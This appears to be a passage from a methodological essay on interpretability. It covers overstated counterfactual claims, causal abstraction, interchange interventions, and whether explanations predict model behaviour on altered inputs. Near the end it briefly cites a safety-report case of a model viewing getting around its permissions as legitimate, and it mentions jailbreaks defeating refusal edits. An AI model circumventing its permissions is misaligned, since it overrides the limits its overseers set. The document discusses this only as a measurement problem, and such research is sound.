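Joshi and colleagues argue that interpretability papers often state counterfactual claims on the basis of correlations. For example, a paper might report a probe result as "the model encodes sentiment", which suggests that the output would have been different if the encoded sentiment had been. They had language models label 186 claims from 50 papers. In 53.5% of cases, the wording was stronger than the method justified, or 47% if they excused some conventional phrases. In 12.4% of cases it was two levels too strong, as when a probe is the only evidence for "encodes".

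These figures depend heavily on the labelling rules, which treat "encodes" and "represents" as counterfactual claims, although many researchers use "encodes" to mean only that a probe can read the property. The labelling models' estimates of the size of the gaps also agreed only moderately. Joshi and colleagues acknowledge that the survey measures how readers could take a claim, not what its authors meant or whether the findings are correct. Still, the counterfactual reading is the more dangerous one for someone deciding whether to edit a model.

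Their remedy is to state what was measured, which interventions the claim covers, and which alternatives the evidence does not rule out. The following example applies this to sentiment.

| Method | Quantity measured | Interventions | Alternative still open |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Probe | Accuracy on new reviews | None | Later layers ignore the information |
| Sparse autoencoder | Share of variance rebuilt | None | Other directions rebuild it equally well |
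| Written description | Share of new texts sorted correctly | None | The feature follows a word that often accompanies praise |
| Steering | Change in the probability of praise | Adding αv at the tested strengths | The model normally uses another direction |

The same approach improves claims that already rest on interventions. "BERT represents number along eight directions" could become "Reversing and enlarging eight coordinates at layer 8, at every position, cut the share of correct verbs from 91.7% to 15.4% on these sentences". The second version is clumsier, but an engineer can see exactly which edit it supports. It also leaves open the possibility that the directions carry the form of the verb rather than the number of the subject.

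How many alternatives matter depends on the purpose. Someone who only wants to classify reviews can accept any mixture of the coordinates that still lets a linear probe separate positive from negative. Steering may require only finding the subspace that holds sentiment, without knowing what each direction within it does. Joshi and colleagues suggest, however, that editing one piece of knowledge requires separating the individual coordinates.

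### When rerunning the network is enough

Researchers can check counterfactual claims about activations by rerunning the network, so Joshi and colleagues' view that counterfactual claims remain largely unverifiable is too strong for these cases. In one of their examples, a model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris", and the question is whether it would have written "Rome" if layer 5 had held the activation it has for "The Colosseum is in". They argue that the answer requires a causal model of whatever hidden conditions produced the original run. Here the network itself is that causal model, so anyone with the weights can copy in the activation and see whether the output is "Rome".

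Geiger, Harding and Icard point out that only computing resources limit researchers' access to an artificial network. Joshi and colleagues count patching on a single prompt as counterfactual evidence in their labelling guide, which is hard to reconcile with their general claim.

Researchers can also determine whether a feature was necessary for a particular answer by rerunning the model, as long as they specify whether other components may compensate or are held at their original activations.

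Researchers who run a patching experiment on 500 prompts have 500 counterfactuals, which they usually average. An average change of 2 in the log odds of "are" could mean that the log odds changed by 2 on every prompt, or by 4 on half of them and not at all on the rest. Reporting the result for each prompt would distinguish these cases without further experiments.

Joshi and colleagues' argument is stronger when a counterfactual is about a concept. "Had the review been positive", like "had the subject been plural", doesn't specify an edit, so someone has to decide what should stay the same, such as the film's genre and the length of the review.

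Controlled examples can help with that decision. Joshi and colleagues describe an autoencoder that learns from pairs of texts differing in a few concepts and, under certain assumptions, provably recovers the concepts that vary. But if sentiment and topic always changed together in the pairs, the autoencoder couldn't separate them, and neither could a researcher who used the same pairs to define what "had the review been positive" means.

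Some counterfactuals are about the weights, such as whether a model would have given the same answer if it had learned different facts. To answer these, researchers have to decide which training texts to change and then train the model again, rather than rerun the finished model with an edited activation.

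## Predicting behaviour on new inputs

Many people who ask how a model works want to know what it will do with inputs nobody has tried. Geiger, Harding and Icard argue that an account can match a system under every intervention on a fixed task and still not help predict what the system will do with new inputs.

The two adders give the same answer for every pair of numbers from 10 to 99. But if someone types 08 and 05, the carry adder gets 13 from the ones digits, writes 3, carries 1 and displays 13. The look-up adder has no entry for 08, so it can't answer. With a sufficiently contrived map, the carry adder's algorithm also matches a network that has memorised all 8,100 sums, but this match gives no reason to expect that the network can add 08 and 05.

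### Shapes, faces and arrows

Geiger, Harding and Icard give the example of a child who is shown cards with two shapes and two faces and has to say whether the shapes are related in the same way as the faces. The child gets every card right. A natural hypothesis is that the child uses the equality algorithm, judging each pair separately and then comparing the two judgements. The experimenters then replace the faces with arrows pointing up or down, which the child can tell apart. If the hypothesis is right, the child can apply the same method to the arrows and should succeed. But two kinds of shape and two expressions make only 16 cards, so the child could have memorised them instead, and would then have no answer for a card with arrows.

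People see only a small sample of what a system does and want an explanation to cover the rest. Tasks such as recognising sameness or summarising a text are also open-ended, so no list of inputs defines them. But a system can match an algorithm on every listed input, under every intervention, and still be unable to fit a new input into that algorithm. Predicting the system's behaviour on new inputs therefore requires more than causal abstraction. Geiger, Harding and Icard use this argument to try to justify the intuition that the circuit M\* doesn't really implement the equality algorithm.

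The philosopher Nicholas Shea proposed a related condition in 2007. He argued that we can justifiably say a system represents something only if the supposed representation plays a pivotal role in how the system generalises. If the child failed with arrows, whatever the child used to compare the faces would represent, at best, sameness of expression rather than sameness in general.

One can object that explaining a behaviour does not require predicting new cases. Hooke's law explains the pull of a gently stretched spring, even though the law fails beyond the elastic limit. Similarly, the child may compare faces in a way that works only for faces, and the hypothesis would still correctly explain the answers on the 16 cards. Geiger, Harding and Icard concede most of this objection for a single, precisely defined behaviour.

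The objection seems right, but it means people have to state which inputs their explanations cover. The original cards are enough evidence that "the child compares the two expressions", but showing that "the child recognises sameness" also requires evidence from the arrows.

But a child with two separate procedures, one for faces and one for arrows, would also succeed, so success with the arrows doesn't by itself show that the child uses the same procedure for both. In a neural network, we can run a more informative test by checking whether the same internal variable takes the right value when the arrows appear.

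### Checking a variable on altered inputs

*Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (Huang, Tao and colleagues, 2025) uses this kind of check to predict when a language model's answer is wrong. It covers five tasks, tested mainly on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The model had to say whether a price was between two bounds, pick out the name that a sentence doesn't repeat, name the country a city is in, answer multiple-choice exam questions, and avoid identifying passages from Harry Potter after being told to pretend not to know the books.

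They then altered the inputs in ways that shouldn't matter to the task but made the model less accurate. Replacing the dollar sign with a lira sign, for example, lowered its accuracy on prices from 96% to 91%.

Their main method is called *counterfactual simulation*. For the task with names, it works like this:

1. The researchers use distributed alignment search (DAS) on familiar sentences that the model gets right. This finds a subspace that carries the position of the right name, first or second.
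2. They run the model on an altered sentence and record its activation in that subspace.
3. They copy the recorded activation into runs on several familiar sentences.
4. They check each new answer. If the altered sentence calls for its second name, each familiar run should now output its own second name.
5. The share of runs that do so is the score for the altered sentence. A high score predicts that the model's answer to that sentence is right.

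The price task has two such variables, one for each bound. If the price was below the lower bound, the model seemed to answer "no" without checking the upper one.

Huang and colleagues compared this method with the model's confidence, the probability it gave to the words of its own answer. They also trained two probes to predict whether an answer was right, one from the activation at the last word of the prompt and the other from the subspace that DAS found. Each score below is the chance that a method ranks a randomly chosen right answer above a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing scores 0.5. For confidence, the table shows the best of four versions.

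| Alteration | Model's accuracy | Confidence | Probe, last word | Probe, DAS subspace | Simulation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prices in another currency | 96% → 91% | 0.631 | 0.627 | 0.693 | 0.856 |
| Names in Chinese | 98% → 83% | 0.767 | 0.607 | 0.806 | 0.997 |
| Different example cities | 90% → 78% | 0.739 | 0.858 | 0.917 | 0.931 |
| Extra option: "The correct answer is A" | 65% → 55% | 0.770 | 0.694 | 0.694 | 0.810 |
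| Longer Harry Potter passages | 97% → 96% | 0.931 | 0.830 | 0.828 | 0.860 |
| Reworded Harry Potter question | 97% → 92% | 0.739 | 0.648 | 0.650 | 0.772 |

Counterfactual simulation did best in eight of the ten altered settings, and its average score was 13.84% higher than that of earlier methods. Its advantage was largest where the alteration hurt the model's performance most. In the task with countries, the prompt gave two example cities before the question. When both cities were in Vietnam, the model was 89% accurate, and confidence and simulation scored about the same (0.933 and 0.932). When both were in Suriname, the model was 72% accurate, and confidence scored only 0.739, while simulation still scored 0.931.

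On unaltered inputs, simulation often had no advantage. Confidence did slightly better than simulation on the exam questions (0.810 against 0.785), and the last-word probe did better on prices (0.955 against 0.907). Someone who compared the methods only on familiar prices would have chosen the probe, but its score fell to 0.627 when the currency changed.

Locating a variable wasn't enough to make good predictions. Huang and colleagues also tried *value probing*, which trains a classifier to read the variable's value from the subspace and uses the classifier's confidence as the score. On names in Chinese it achieved 0.611, compared with 0.997 for simulation. Simulation may have done better because it passes the activation through the model's own later layers, which process it as they would in a normal run.

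A high interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) didn't guarantee good predictions either. Subspaces with a higher IIA generally gave better predictions, but this stopped being true as IIA approached 1. Some early-layer activations had strong effects on the answer but were poor predictors of whether it was right. Huang and colleagues suggest that these activations encode easy variables, which the model computes correctly even when it goes on to make a mistake.

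The method requires a known algorithm. For the exam questions, the researchers had one only for how the model selects an option, which doesn't explain how it handles law or algebra. The method also requires running the model on the new input first, so an engineer could use it to flag a doubtful answer about lira, but not to work out in advance which currencies will cause errors.

Geiger, Harding and Icard think these results support their argument, and suggest that the results may help justify preferring linear maps. A variable can help predict behaviour on new inputs only if the network itself computes it for those inputs, which is unlikely if a contrived map does most of the computation. This is plausible, but Huang and colleagues didn't compare linear maps with more flexible ones. The failure of Sutter and colleagues' eight-layer maps on names absent from training is more direct evidence.

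### Simplified models that diverge

Researchers often study a simplified version of a network because it is easier to understand. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) tested whether simplified versions still behave like the original on new data. They trained small transformers on sequences with 20 types of bracket, nested up to ten deep. The task was to predict the correct closing bracket when the matching opening bracket was at least ten positions back.

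An attention head weights earlier positions by comparing a vector for the current position, the query, with a vector for each earlier position, the key. Friedman and colleagues reduced the keys and queries in a network's second layer to the few dimensions along which they varied most. With four dimensions kept, the simplified network made nearly the same predictions as the original on familiar arrangements of brackets. On new arrangements, the original was still almost always right, but the simplified network often disagreed with it. The simplified vectors seemed to preserve coarse information, such as whether a bracket was at an odd or even depth, but lose finer differences that the original needed for new arrangements.

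*Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) describes a small network in which the two dimensions with the most variation were enough to identify an easy feature perfectly. Accuracy on a hard feature stayed at chance until the researchers kept at least four dimensions. This suggests that the amount of variation along a direction is a poor guide to how much the network depends on it.

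Another simplification failed in the opposite way. Friedman and colleagues made the head attend only to the position it ranked highest. This version matched the original on familiar and new arrangements but did slightly better on brackets nested more deeply than any in training, so an engineer who relied on it would have expected too few mistakes from the original.

The problem also appeared in larger models trained on Java code. Simplified versions agreed with the originals less often on JavaScript, PHP and Go than on Java, although deeper nesting within Java made no clear difference. The worst case came when Friedman and colleagues simplified a head that behaved like an induction head. Agreement on words repeated from earlier in the code was then 75% for Java and as low as 61% for the other languages.

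These experiments simplified one component at a time in fairly small models, so the size of the gaps may be different in large models. They still show that close agreement on familiar data is weak evidence of agreement on other data, even when the simplification acts inside the network.

### Predictions from observation alone

A causal account isn't always necessary for predicting behaviour on new inputs. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained 270 small transformers to accept or reject strings of brackets. In the training data, every string with equal numbers of opening and closing brackets was also properly nested. A network could therefore give the same answers in training whether it learned to count brackets or to check their nesting. The two rules disagree on strings like "())(", which has equal numbers but isn't properly nested.

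On familiar strings, some attention heads distinguished the positions where closing brackets had outnumbered opening ones so far. Networks with these heads usually followed the nesting rule on new strings. But when Li and colleagues ablated the heads, they found that some types had been suppressing the rule. In a second experiment, on networks that turned statements into questions, a similar attention pattern also predicted the rule on new sentences, but ablation did not change the networks' behaviour on those sentences.

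These heads are like the barometer. They help someone find out which rule a network follows, but removing them is not a way to make it stop. Li and colleagues accept this and call their aim instrumentalist, meaning they want successful predictions and don't insist that the nesting pattern is the mechanism. They point out that geneticists use correlations the same way, such as the one between red hair and tolerance to painkillers. However, they found their correlation across hundreds of similar networks, and an engineer with one large model may have nothing comparable.

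They also found that the effect of an ablation on familiar strings was only weakly correlated with its effect on new ones. Even a correct measurement of an intervention's effect on familiar inputs may therefore be a poor guide to its effect on new ones.

Some of the one-layer networks accepted any new string that began with an opening bracket and rejected all others. They can't have relied on this rule for familiar strings, because it wrongly accepts half of the strings they should reject, and all the networks were at least 99% accurate. Li and colleagues suspect that the rule was left over from early training and that the networks had learned to suppress it only on familiar data. An explanation could therefore match the networks' behaviour on familiar data without including this rule.

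Karvonen and colleagues tried observation on a much wider range of behaviours in 2026. In one case, the language model Gemma gave the wrong range for a function called randomNum(max, min) in 26 of 30 attempts, answering that randomNum(10, 2) returned numbers from 2 to 9 instead of 2 to 11. When the researchers renamed the parameters a and b, it made the mistake in only one of 30 attempts. AI agents had to predict whether such edits would change a behaviour. An edit counted as a change if the behaviour's frequency moved by at least 50 percentage points, and as no change if it moved by at most 15.

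The three activation-reading tools that failed to help the agents were a sparse autoencoder and two tools that describe activations in ordinary language. Their output usually mentioned both the edited part of the prompt and the behaviour, but rarely how the two were related. One tool's output included an explicit causal link for only 0.6% of the edits that changed the behaviour. Karvonen and colleagues conclude that causal claims based on such tools are only suggestive.

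This doesn't count against Huang and colleagues' method. Karvonen and colleagues excluded steering and activation patching because an agent that could intervene could come close to running the experiment it was supposed to predict. Li and colleagues also had an easier problem, since they knew which rules they wanted to tell apart and could look for a matching pattern.

### Carrying a causal finding to a new setting

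Medical researchers face the same problem when they want to apply the results of a trial elsewhere. *Generalised Transportability via Causal Abstractions* (Felekis, Giampouras and colleagues, 2026) describes a city hospital network that has tested a respiratory therapy, which doctors want to use in a rural region where people's ages and the air quality are different. Pearl and Elias Bareinboim's theory of *transportability* gives conditions under which researchers can work out the therapy's effect in the new population.

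The two populations must share a causal graph, and researchers must know which mechanisms may differ between them. They also need experimental results from the first population and usually observations from the second. They can then use the theory either to derive a formula for the effect in the second population or to prove that these data can't determine it.

Suppose that only the age distribution differs. If z stands for an age group, the formula is

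new effect = Σ (effect in group z) × (share of group z in the new population).

If the therapy raises the recovery rate by 20 percentage points in younger patients and 5 in older ones, it raises the overall rate by 17 points in a city where 80% of patients are younger and by 11 in a region where 40% are. This calculation works only if the therapy has the same effect on people of the same age in both places. If an unmeasured factor such as income affects both who gets the therapy and how well they recover, there may be no formula for calculating the effect.

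A language model has the same weights, and so the same mechanisms, whether it processes legal documents or newspapers. Only the frequency of each kind of input changes. Hao and Linzen's edit at the subject's position in BERT's early layers worked almost every time in sentences without a second cue to the subject's number and never in sentences with one. If 60% of newspaper sentences and 20% of legal sentences lacked a second cue, we would expect the edit to make about 60% of verbs wrong in newspapers and 20% in legal documents.

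This prediction assumes that a second cue is the only relevant difference. Legal sentences might also be longer or contain constructions that Hao and Linzen didn't test, and the formula can't predict the effect of a kind of sentence that the experiment left out. Joshi and colleagues make a similar point about refusals. An experiment can show that an edit makes a model refuse harmful requests under the tested conditions, but this doesn't justify claiming that the edit will work against new jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get around a model's safeguards.

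Further training is a different kind of change because it alters the weights. Engineers would then need to know which parts of the computation had changed, and would usually have to repeat at least some of the experiments.

When no exact formula is available, Felekis and colleagues calculate a range for the new effect by assuming a limit on how far the mechanisms may differ. In the simple case above, if the therapy's effect in each age group could be up to 3 points higher or lower in the rural region, the overall effect would be between 8 and 14 points. Their own method handles whole causal models. In tests on simulated data and one ecological dataset, its ranges contained the true effect when the assumed limit was large enough to cover the actual change. They did not test it on neural networks. Someone applying it to a language model would have to justify the limit, which is hard when nobody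 knows what the new prompts will be like.

### Judging methods by what they achieve

Some researchers now care less about whether an explanation reveals a network's mechanism. Joshi and colleagues describe this as a shift towards *pragmatic interpretability*, which judges methods by how well they do on measurable tasks that stand in for the real goal. This position has much in its favour. For instance, concepts extracted from a chess program have helped grandmasters play better, without anyone first having to settle what makes a feature real.

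When a task is measurable, researchers also have to compare their tools with simpler methods. Karvonen and colleagues' tools produced relevant descriptions that could easily have impressed a reader, but agents did just as well by reading the transcript. Karvonen and colleagues add that most case studies in published safety reports on AI models lack such a comparison, so it is unclear how much the tools in those studies contributed.

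This approach is compatible with causal analysis. Huang and colleagues scored their methods on a measurable task, and the causal method usually did best. But its advantage was clear only because they had included altered inputs. A pragmatist who tested only on familiar data would have found no fault with Friedman and colleagues' four-dimensional simplification or with the networks that later classified strings by their first bracket.

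Pragmatists can and should add altered inputs to their tests, but they can't include alterations nobody has thought of, and a score on one set of inputs doesn't show where an explanation will stop predicting well. Joshi and colleagues argue that causal inference can help by specifying the assumptions under which success should carry over to other inputs. Engineers can also use a causal account to choose what to test. For example, if a model compares a price with two bounds, an engineer might try giving the bounds in different currencies. The account may be incomplete, so the other tests are still needed.

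The pragmatic standard is hardest to apply where nobody can check the answer. Karvonen and colleagues could score every prediction by running the edited prompt, but a claim in a safety report, such as that a model viewed getting around its permissions as legitimate, is harder to test. As they point out, this claim is reassuring only if the model would have respected the restriction had it not held that view, and it is often difficult to design an experiment that changes only that view. The behaviours in such reports also tend to be more sophisticated than coding mistakes. The tools may work better on them, but results on the checkable task can't show whether they do.
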